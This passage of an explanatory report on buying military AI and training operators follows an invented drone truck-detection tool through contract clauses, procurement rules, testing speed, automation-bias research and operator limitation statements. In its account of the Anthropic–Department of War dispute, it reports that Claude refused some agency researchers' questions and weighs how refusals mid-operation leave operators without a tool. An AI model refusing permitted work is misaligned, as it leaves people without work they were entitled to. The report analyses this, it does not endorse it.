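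Paragraphs 198 to 204 do not mention notice of updates, incident reports or a right to pass findings to operators, so a team has to add these itself. The team needs notice of updates because paragraph 172 requires new tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. A model can lose one ability while gaining another, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. An update might make the truck tool better in snow but worse in summer. Notice matters even more if the buyer rents the tool through a cloud platform, which Goussac and Boulanin call "AI as a service". The supplier can then replace the model overnight, and the brigade may have no old version to go back to.

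Incident reports are valuable because a supplier hears about failures from all its customers, including failures a buyer hasn't yet seen itself. Another army may have discovered the snow problem last winter. The right to pass on findings matters because suppliers often mark their documents as confidential, and some commercial software licences forbid customers to publish test results. These restrictions could leave a buyer unsure whether it may put a failure rate on a card for its operators, especially if some of them belong to an allied force.

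### A clause for the truck tool

The brigade could have put the following clause in its contract. The clause, like the tool, is invented, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to national law.

> 1. The Supplier shall deliver, with each version of the tool, a record of the video used to train and test that version. For each source, the record shall state the place, month, weather, road surface, camera and flying height, and the number of military and civilian trucks shown.
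> 2. The Supplier shall list every condition in which it has reason to believe that the tool finds fewer than 90% of military trucks or wrongly marks more than 2% of civilian trucks, counted by vehicle. It shall test the tool on dry, wet and snow-covered roads and in dust, and report the results for each condition separately.
> 3. The Buyer may test any version on its own video, without the Supplier present, and need not give the Supplier that video.
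> 4. The Supplier shall give 14 days' notice of any change to the model or its threshold, and shall not install the change until the Buyer agrees in writing. For 12 months after a change, the Buyer may return to the previous version.
> 5. The Supplier shall report, within 72 hours of learning of it, any failure that could affect the Buyer's use of the tool, including a failure in any other product that uses the same model. The report need not name other customers.
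> 6. The Buyer may give any information it obtains under this clause to anyone who operates, commands, tests or legally reviews the use of the tool, including members of allied forces. No confidentiality marking limits this right.
> 7. If the Supplier withholds information about a failure it knew of, the Buyer may return the tool for a full refund.

The brigade would have got the most from the first two paragraphs if it had also asked for the same information in its tender. A supplier with no snow video would then have had to admit this while the brigade could still choose another tool. If the clause had been only in the contract, the supplier would have had to film in snow or pay someone else to, and it would have raised its price.

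The supplier may object to the fifth paragraph because another army's failures could be secret, although a description such as "misses trucks on snow" need not identify that army. The seventh paragraph is hard to enforce because the brigade would have to prove what the supplier knew. Dated test records would help, which is another reason to ask for them. A single brigade may have too little bargaining power to get these terms from a company that sells the same model to millions of people.

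### Gaps in the British and American rules

Standard terms would spare each team from negotiating alone. According to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, the ministry's standard conditions are about patents, designs and technical documentation, and do not deal properly with training data, model weights or the settings that AI depends on. CSIS wants new standard clauses for each of these and for evaluation data.

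It also recommends that suppliers above a certain threshold disclose which underlying models and third-party components they use, and in which countries the system runs. A neutral third party would hold copies of the weights and training data in case the supplier failed or refused access. Contracts would name in advance who decides whether to retrain the model and which events prompt that decision, such as declining performance or incident reports from operators. The first snow could be one such event for the truck tool.

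CSIS proposes a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on new data from the same operating domain, and full requalification only for material changes. This would save time, but even a routine update may materially change how a learned model behaves. Retraining the truck tool on another summer's video would count as routine, yet it could change which trucks the tool finds on wet roads. Routine updates therefore still need a short test in every condition that matters.

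The brief also proposes training procurement staff, giving buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary for AI systems, and developing a market of independent companies that can test AI for the ministry. Its proposals are based on policy arguments and experience, and CSIS does not show that contracts with such terms have produced fewer failures.

Buyers can also gather evidence without waiting for suppliers. The ministry recently launched the AI Model Arena, which CSIS describes as a working pilot. It tests models in realistic mission settings, with varied inputs and adversarial conditions, rather than on a fixed dataset as an ordinary benchmark would. It does not yet have permanent status, a published plan that suppliers can prepare for, or a defined process for using its results in checks after purchase. CSIS also wants it to cover more uses and be able to test at the necessary security classifications.

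Goussac and Boulanin make three recommendations to states generally:

1. Adapt procurement so that it puts legal obligations and commitments on responsible military AI into effect, beginning with explicit references to them in procurement rules.
2. Publish what suppliers must provide, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols.
3. Discuss procurement in international talks on military AI, so that states can learn from one another and develop a common vocabulary.

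The second would help most with the information problem. If every supplier must report its test results in snow, an honest supplier no longer loses the sale to a competitor that withholds them. Suppliers would know the thresholds and could tune their products to pass, so buyers would still need to keep their test data secret. Goussac and Boulanin base their recommendations on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop. They found it hard to establish how states that have made such commitments are carrying them out.

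In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software since 2020. They followed two invented programmes through the planning phase, because studying real purchases would have taken years and required access to internal records. One programme was for an AI tool that recommends targets, and the other was for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. Comparing the two let them separate gaps that affect AI from gaps that affect all software.

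For each programme, they worked through five situations, including obtaining and labelling data, designing tests and managing the system after release. They looked for usable guidance on each situation and rated it explicit, partial or absent. Explicit guidance assigns a role, sets a trigger for a decision or states what a document must contain. Partial guidance is relevant but too vague to apply consistently.

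In one example, the rules require the targeting programme to plan how it will protect its data and secure the rights to use them, but do not specify what it must record about where the data came from, how good the labels must be, or which data the supplier must deliver for later retraining. Lugo and Davis rated this coverage as partial. The pathway generally handled cybersecurity and delivery in small steps well, but gave weak or no direction on training data, tracing models, when to retrain and what to do when performance declines. Supplementary documents filled some gaps, but each programme office had to find them and decide how to apply them. Lugo and Davis recommend a variant of the pathway for AI and more specific planning documents.

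Their ratings are judgements about texts, so they cannot measure how often a programme office forgets to ask for training data. Their list of principal documents omits DoD Manual 5000.101 on operational testing, so they may underestimate the guidance on testing, although that manual would not fill the gap in contract terms.

In June 2023, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon issue department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, and that the services then issue their own. The list Lugo and Davis compiled in November 2025 includes Pentagon guidance on responsible AI and on testing, and a government-wide memorandum on buying AI, but no department-wide instruction on how to acquire it. This suggests that the Pentagon had still not followed GAO's main recommendation more than two years later.

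### The argument over speed

Every item in the sample clause takes time, and armed forces are under pressure to buy faster. The US F-35 fighter went from concept in the mid-1990s to first delivery in 2011, whereas suppliers told British MPs that AI products take weeks or months, as Goussac and Boulanin report. In April 2026 the UK opened a procurement route for software and AI that is meant to take three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award, according to CSIS.

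The United States has gone further. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary) directed his department to become an "AI-first" force. One of its aims is to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

Supporters of speed argue first that delay does military harm. Suppose the drones in the invented example film 10 military and 1,000 civilian trucks a day. The analysts, who can watch only a quarter of the video, find 2 of the 10 military trucks. A tool that performs as it did in the autumn trial would find about 9. In a three-month delay, the brigade would therefore miss more than 600 sightings of military trucks. It would also avoid about 1,350 false marks, any of which could lead to a strike on a farm lorry if nobody checks it. Delay does do military harm, but how much that supports speed depends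 on what happens to the marks afterwards.

They also argue that products change within months, so a long trial ends with results for a version that nobody uses any more. In Ukraine, an advantage from AI can also disappear within months as the other side develops countermeasures. This is a good argument against year-long trials but a poor one against testing each version, because if a new version can behave very differently from the old one, the operators' experience also goes out of date with every update.

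They also argue that use reveals faults that no trial would find, but this is true only of faults that people can see. An operator will notice if the tool marks an ambulance or crashes, but not if it fails to mark a truck on a snowy road, so the brigade could use it all winter without learning how many trucks it had missed. To find out, some analysts would have to keep watching the same video without the marks, which would take up part of the time the tool was supposed to save.

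Opponents of skipping tests point out that if nobody looks for a failure before release, the operator is the first to meet it. She usually has less time than a tester, no record of the right answer and no power to change the tool. If the failure leads to a civilian's death, a later update cannot undo it. People who favour speed can answer that testing never finds every failure, so operators will always meet some first, and that soldiers also die because tools they need are stuck in testing. Both points are fair. But one round of filming in snow was enough to find a failure that affected 40 of every 100 trucks, and it is hard to defend skipping a test that takes so little effort.

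The disagreement also concerns who does the testing. In May 2025, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to reduce its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The office oversees the services' operational tests and reports on them to Congress. Hegseth said that some of its work was redundant and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless. The services kept their own testers, so the cut mainly affects independent scrutiny of their results, which matters more when a programme has a 30-day deadline and its own testers are under pressure to finish.

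A buyer can do a good deal in 30 days if it prepares. Testers can try a new version on a few hundred trucks in that time, but they can't collect new video of snow in summer. If the brigade saves its winter video and withholds it from suppliers, it can test every new version against snow within days. It can then release the tool first to one unit whose analysts are still watching the roads, with the tool disconnected from the artillery. The case for speed is convincing for that kind of release, but much weaker for a tool that sends its marks directly to the artillery.

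### A supplier that called its product unfit

Suppliers usually have to be pressed to discuss what their product can't do, but in 2026 Anthropic insisted on it. According to the court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the company told the US Department of War that its Claude models were not yet safe enough to run fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. It wanted the government to agree not to use Claude for either.

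The department held that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). It also said it did not want either of the two disputed uses. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want AI weapons that "operate without human involvement" (WFMD radio). In practice, the two sides therefore disagreed about who would decide doubtful cases.

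On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The designation threatened a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and the company's business with other defence contractors. Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". Lin found that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Mondaq. She also found that the department's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the technology works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if asked.

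On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under the other law. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The majority held that this law, unlike the one in the California case, does not require the supplier to have a bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought it does.

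Some of the evidence was weaker than it first appears. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had resolved the refusals. The court still found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could, in theory, push updates to it. A term like the fourth paragraph of the sample clause, which bars updates without the buyer's consent, addresses the concern about updates but not restrictions that the supplier trained in from the start.

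The case remains open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Meanwhile, the department may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for department work, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

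The dispute is partly about whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, a factual question that the department could test. It is also about who may decide to use Claude even if it isn't reliable enough, which is a question for law and politics. The claim that Claude is unfit suits weapons better than surveillance, because the objection to surveillance would remain even if the model were very accurate. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the department's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Anthropic's defenders can answer that the developer knows the model's weaknesses best, and that a warning is easy to ignore once the contract is signed.

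A buyer can use its contracts to require the supplier to state which uses the product is unfit for, with evidence, and to settle separately who has the final say over its use. Otherwise, other suppliers may conclude from Anthropic's dispute that it is safer not to disclose unfit uses. There is no public evidence yet that they have, and a supplier that discloses a weakness without forbidding a use would be in a different position from Anthropic.

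The contract should also require the supplier to list the tasks the model will refuse or abandon, and the buyer should test that list like any other claim. If the model refuses a request during an operation, the operator loses a tool she was counting on, even if the supplier had good reasons for the restriction.

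## What an operator has to understand

By the time the hypothetical truck tool reaches the brigade's operators, testers have measured its recall in clear air, dust and snow, and the supplier may have disclosed more about it. An operator needs the part of this information that helps her decide whether to trust what the screen shows on the road she is watching, in the current weather.

Operator understanding is the ability to predict when a system will be wrong. Testers can measure it with the paused-video test, in which the operator predicts the marks the system will make.

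She can do well on that test without knowing how the model works. An engineer who can explain weights and training to a class still cannot work out from them that this tool misses trucks in dust, while a new recruit can learn it from one sentence. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* describes a large study in which people played an online game alongside an AI agent. Those who won more often had better estimates of the agent's abilities, and the researchers concluded that understanding the underlying technology is not enough without studying behaviour. (The result doesn't settle which came first, since people who win may also pay closer attention.)

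Trust is also different, because it is an attitude and can be strong or weak whatever the system does. An operator who has a fair amount of trust in the tool, but trusts it equally on damp and dusty roads, cannot predict its errors. An operator who knows only its average accuracy cannot predict them either. The tool found 91% of the military trucks in the brigade's autumn trial, but she cannot use that figure to work out which trucks it is more likely to miss.

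### What it is worth to know about dust

The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the system where it is likely to be right and checking or overriding it where it is not. The benefit can be roughly estimated from the autumn trial, which covered 1,000 military trucks, 900 in clear air and 100 in dust. Suppose an operator watching the video without the tool recognises 80% of military trucks in any weather, and an operator following the tool reports exactly the trucks it marks.

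| What the operator does | Found in clear air | Found in dust | Found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always follows the tool | 95% | 55% | 91% |
| Follows the tool except in dust | 95% | 80% | 93.5% |

Knowing about dust raises the share of trucks the operator finds by only 2.5 percentage points overall, because only one truck in ten was in dust. But dust occurs around convoys, and among trucks in dust, this knowledge raises the share she finds from 55% to 80%.

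The overall gain is the share of trucks in dust multiplied by the difference between her recall there and the tool's. On a dry day when half the trucks are in dust, always following the tool finds 75% of them, which is worse than ignoring it. Following it except in dust finds 87.5%. When more than three in eight trucks are in dust, an operator who relies on the 91% average would do better with the tool switched off, but she could not tell this from the average.

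The gain also depends on how well she spots trucks in dust. If she finds only 62% of them, as the brigade's analysts did, the overall gain shrinks to less than one percentage point. She also needs time to watch the dusty stretches herself.

A vague version of the rule can do harm. Suppose 200 of the trucks in clear air were on damp unpaved roads, and the operator has heard that the tool "has trouble on dirt tracks", so she ignores it on every unpaved road. She gains 25 trucks in dust but loses 30 on the damp tracks, and her overall figure falls to 90.5%, slightly below what she would get by always following the tool.

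### Errors that people can learn

Operators might learn such rules from experience. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied when people manage this. They call the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong the error boundary. Formally, it is a function that takes an input and the system's answer, and returns "true" if the answer is correct and "false" otherwise. A person's mental model of the boundary is her own version of that function, built from the features she can see. The two may never match exactly, because the system may respond to features she can't see.

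The researchers hired online workers to play a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours went past, and an AI adviser called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. A worker could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that computed the correct answer but paid nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only when Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves. Workers found out after every round whether they had made the right choice, and they could earn well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

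On average, the workers' choices moved closer to the best possible ones as they played. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, but she kept accepting its advice on small blue circles and lost more. After more mistakes she worked out that colour didn't matter, and from about the 45th round she made few errors. Bansal and colleagues describe two ways of getting the boundary wrong. A person can expect failures where the system is reliable, as the operator who ignores the tool on all dirt tracks does, or miss cases where it fails, as this worker did with small blue circles.

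The team varied the rule behind Marvin's errors. Workers earned more when the rule had one part, such as "red and square", than when it had two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, since they had more possible rules to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. In some games, Marvin was wrong only 70% or 85% of the time inside the rule and never wrong outside it, and workers still improved with practice. In another, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the rule and 15% of the time outside it, and the share of workers choosing correctly stayed close to half. The payments may partly explain this, because accepting Marvin's advice outside the rule earned only 1 cent on average in that version, which gave workers little reward to guide them.

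The experiment had 25 workers in each condition. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it is. Coloured shapes are also very different from drone video. But the differences from military work mostly make things harder for an operator, who rarely learns whether each decision was right and may never find out that the tool missed a truck.

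The truck tool's errors in dust are of the kind that workers found hardest to learn, because they occur on both sides of the boundary, in clear air as well as in dust. The tool misses 5% of military trucks in clear air and 45% in dust. In the autumn trial, it missed 45 trucks in each condition. Even an operator who heard about all 90 misses might reasonably conclude that dust made no difference. To see the pattern, she would also have to count the trucks the tool found in each condition, which testers do routinely but operators can't be expected to do.

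A buyer can consider the pattern of errors when choosing between products. Suppose one tool finds 91% of trucks, and its misses follow no pattern anyone can see. Another finds 98% in clear air but only 8% in dust, or 89% overall. The first is better if the operators don't know that the second performs badly in dust. If they do know, and watch the dusty stretches themselves, they find about 96% of the trucks with the second tool, compared with 91% with the first. For this reason, Bansal and colleagues advise developers to prefer simple, consistent errors, even if accuracy is slightly lower.

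They also cite their own earlier finding that an update can make a team perform worse even though it makes the AI more accurate, if the new version fails in cases where people had learned to trust the old one. An operator's understanding therefore applies to one version of a system. The evidence on this is still thin. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

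### Leaning too far, or not far enough

Automation bias, or accepting a system's output too readily, leads people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI affects these tendencies. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

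In most rounds, the participant then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change her answer. The survey attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure was 25% among people with a little background and 16% among those with the most, after statistical adjustment. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make an operator more gullible than no introduction would.

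That reading goes somewhat beyond the data. A changed answer is a sign of automation bias only if the advice was wrong, and the curve counts changes after good and bad advice together. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice from an extensively tested adviser. Few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Most importantly for a buyer, "background" here meant general knowledge, familiarity and experience. Nobody told the participants when this adviser would be wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well people use that information.

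Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer against a guide, and at cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer.

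The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of those cases, and the civilians in 9.0%. These figures are low partly because the total includes cases where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets' response is encouraging for anyone who hopes to influence operators by giving them test results.

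But the cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. They rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the cases of disagreement, and the civilians in 45.1%. An operator who treated the truck tool this way would miss many of the trucks it finds in clear air. Calibrated reliance requires both resisting bad advice and accepting good advice, and the cadets did better than the civilians only at the first.

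It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it, but in their analysis a person's background in AI did not predict errors after they controlled for group. The cadets had higher practice scores, 77% against 52%, but still did better when the analysis adjusted for this. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT and its competitors were in wide use. The cadets were students answering a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, with no one's life at stake.

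The design could measure only errors of commission, because every participant answered before the adviser did. An operator who looks at an unmarked snowy road and moves on to another feed makes an error of omission. A buyer should therefore be wary of citing the experiment as evidence that trained soldiers will notice what a system leaves out. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for the truck tool, its good performance in clear air will make operators less likely to notice when it fails.

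### Whether a human check makes errors acceptable

Human approval makes an AI system's errors acceptable only if the person approving the results can catch them. That person must be able to notice an error, have information that doesn't come from the system, have time to use it, and be free to disagree. Officials often answer worries about AI errors by pointing to the person who approves the result, which settles who is responsible but doesn't show that these conditions are met. For example, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators in 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

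In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that policymakers have neglected military decision aids because they assume these aids leave human judgment intact. In their view, a system that ranks targets and drafts options shapes the decision before anyone approves it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such aids. Their memo is an argument about likely failures and does not measure how often reviewers miss them, but accidents with an older automated system show how each condition can fail.

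During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The causes were a complex mix of human and machine failures, according to CNAS (2017), which published an analysis by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the operators fired, killing both crew members.

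The error would have been hard to notice, because a wrong classification looks much like a right one on a screen. The Tornado's crew could not have warned anyone either. Their identification equipment, which identifies an aircraft as friendly by answering a radio signal, had probably lost power, but FlightGlobal reports that it appeared to them to be working normally.

That equipment should also have given the battery independent information. Ivor Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that its failure contributed to the accident. Because it had failed, the aircraft gave no reply. An enemy missile would not have replied either, so the independent check seemed to confirm the mistake. It was also dark, and the battery was operating in autonomous mode. FlightGlobal connects this mode with the battery's communications equipment, so "autonomous" appears to mean that the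 battery was working without its usual links to other units, which might have known about the Tornado.

The classification itself pressed the operators to decide quickly. If the object really was an anti-radiation missile, it was heading for their own radar, and every second spent checking would have increased the danger. The brigade's operator has time for a second look if a farm lorry is falsely reported as a military truck, but not if the false report is that she is under attack.

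The operators' rules and habits had made firing the normal response, which limited their freedom to disagree with the system without anyone having to forbid it. According to Caplin, they were following their rules of engagement for self-defence. The inquiry also identified the criteria for classifying targets, the firing doctrine and the training as important factors. Horowitz and Kahn, drawing on Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) among other sources, add that established practice favoured the automated settings.

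These two accidents became famous because the human check failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often Patriot crews caught an error in time. They do show that all four conditions can fail together, and for connected reasons. A buyer who treats the four failures as independent and multiplies their small probabilities will overestimate the protection a human check provides.

Time has become a larger concern since then. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, software that gathers sensor data and helps identify targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Much of the work saved was presumably copying and sorting. But if a hundredth of the staff handles the same number of targets, each person has far more to check, and less time for each target unless the commander sets aside more. At 200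 proposed targets an hour, one reviewer has 18 seconds for each.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning is plausible, and it would be easier to assess if armed forces published how long their staff spend on each target and how many they reject.

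Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets proposed by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect, and attribute the controversial results to the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, the decisive choice was made before any operator saw a target, and giving operators more time would not have changed it. The decisive choice can also come earlier when standing procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Training operators to be sceptical will not help in that case, because they are following procedure rather than showing automation bias.

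A human check is much more useful when the operator knows the condition under which the system fails. The truck tool's operator can notice dust, even though she cannot notice a truck that the tool leaves unmarked in it. She can ask the pilot for another angle, which gives her information that doesn't depend on the tool's marks. She can spend her time on the dusty stretches and leave the rest to the tool. If a superior asks why she overrode it, she can point to the test results. None of this would help under a standing order to report only marked trucks, so the brigade would have to change the order as well.

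### People make mistakes too

Defenders of these systems can rightly point out that people without them also misidentify targets. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment in which cadets with no time limit and a clear picture still misidentified about a quarter of the aircraft in the practice rounds.

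The strike on the school in Minab is harder to classify. Lyngaas reports that members of Congress have asked whether AI was partly at fault, while Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, says that most of the blame has fallen on human error. She argues for stricter limits on military AI and sees the strike as a warning against acting quickly on faulty intelligence. If the data were out of date, either an analyst or an algorithm could have chosen the school, and a reviewer who consulted the same data would have approved it.

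The reply is a good reason to compare a system with the people it would replace, but it is a poor defence of the human check, because the more often people misidentify targets, the fewer of the system's errors they will catch. Someone who argues that the tool is better than the operator can't also rely on the operator to make the tool safe, unless the operator is good at the cases where the tool fails.

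How much the tool helps an operator depends on whether they miss the same trucks. In dust, the invented tool misses 45% of military trucks and the operator misses 20%. If she watches the dusty road with the tool running and reports every truck that either of them finds, only 9% of the trucks escape both, provided their misses are unrelated. If the tool also misses every truck she misses, perhaps because the thickest dust hides them from both, 20% escape and the tool has added nothing. The brigade can find out which case is closer to the truth by showing operators the trial video without the marks and recording which trucks they miss.

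It should repeat that exercise from time to time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to judge for themselves. If the operator's recall in dust fell from 80% to 55% because she had stopped practising, she would still know when to override the tool, but doing so would not help her find more trucks.

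## Telling operators what was found

An operator can act on a test result only if someone puts it into words she can use while watching the road. For the invented truck tool, the testers report a recall of 55% and a false-mark rate of 6% for trucks in dust. She cannot work out from those figures what to look for on the screen or what to do when she sees it.

### Writing a limitation statement

A limitation statement is a short notice to operators about one way a system fails. It describes the condition in which the system fails, what the system then does, how operators can recognise the condition, and what they should do. The table compares a poor statement about dust with a better one, both invented.

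| Part | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Adverse visibility | Trucks driving through thick dust, usually behind another vehicle on a dry, unpaved road |
| Behaviour | Performance may be degraded | The tool leaves 9 of every 20 military trucks unmarked. Only about one mark in six is right |
| Sign | None | Dust hides the truck's wheels. The tool gives no notice of its own |
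| Action | Exercise appropriate caution | Do not report the road as clear. Ask the pilot for a view from upwind, or follow the trucks until they leave the dust. Pass on a mark only after you have seen that truck clearly |

The poor version is too vague to be proved wrong, which may be why a supplier's lawyer would like it. "Adverse visibility" covers fog, rain and dusk, which the autumn trial did not measure. "May be degraded" could describe a loss of one truck in a hundred or of nearly half. "Exercise appropriate caution" doesn't tell an operator what to do, but it lets others blame her if things go wrong.

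The sign needs the most work. The testers must have used some rule to sort the trucks in their autumn video into those in clear air and those in dust. If they counted a truck as in dust whenever its wheels were hidden, but an operator takes "thick dust" to mean dust that hides the whole truck, she will apply the statement to far fewer trucks than the figures describe. The brigade can check this in an hour by showing testers and operators the same 50 clips and asking which ones show thick dust. If they disagree about 15 of them, the wording has to change.

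The obvious action, "check the picture yourself", is weak here because the brigade's analysts found only 62% of military trucks in dust, against the tool's 55%. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a study of friendly fire by infantry, gives another reason for doubt. Participants used a rifle with an identification device that was right either 100% or 60% of the time, and the clarity of the air varied. Both the device's reliability and the clarity of the air affected how many friendly targets they fired on, and the effect of each depended on the other. A human check that works on a clear day may therefore fail in the conditions where operators most need it. Testers should test the action as well as the tool, by giving operators the statement and some dusty video and counting the trucks they find.

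No single person can write all four parts well. The testers know the condition and the behaviour, but operators are better at describing what they can see. The commander has to agree to the action, because a drone that circles upwind of one road is no longer watching another. If nobody can name a visible sign, a limitation statement won't help, and the buyer must restrict the tool or get the supplier to fix it.

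A statement should also cover what nobody has measured. The brigade has a recall figure for snow but no false-mark rate, so it can warn operators that the tool misses about 8 of every 20 military trucks on snow, and it should add that nobody knows how many of the tool's marks are wrong.

### Counts instead of rates

The better version gives the tool's behaviour in counts. Suppose that 1,000 trucks pass and 20 of them are military.

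| | All in clear air | All in dust |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks marked | 19 | 11 |
| Military trucks missed | 1 | 9 |
| Civilian trucks marked | about 10 | about 59 |
| All marks | about 29 | about 70 |
| Marks that are right | about two in three | about one in six |

These counts come from the rates in the autumn trial. In dust, for example, the tool marks 11 of the 20 military trucks (55%) and about 59 of the 980 civilian ones (6%).

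Recall and false-mark rates are of little direct use to an operator because both start from what a truck really is. She doesn't know that. She sees a mark and wants to know whether it is right, and to get there from the rates she needs Bayes' rule:

P(military, given a mark) = (0.55 × 0.02) / (0.55 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

A tool that wrongly marks only 6% of civilian trucks can still be wrong about most of its marks when military trucks are rare. Hardly anyone works this out at a screen, and a common mistake is to assume that about 94% of the marks are right. An operator who is told that 11 of 70 marks are right doesn't need to do the calculation, because the counts already include the rarity of military trucks.

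Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave people problems of this kind, many of them about medical tests. People reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problem used probabilities and in 46% when it used natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled the research and also found an advantage for natural frequencies, but with lower averages of about 4% for probabilities and 24% for natural frequencies. Most people still get the answer wrong with counts, so whoever writes the statement should work it out for them and write "about one mark in six is right". People solved these word problems at a desk, so the results don't show how much an operator remembers an hour into her shift.

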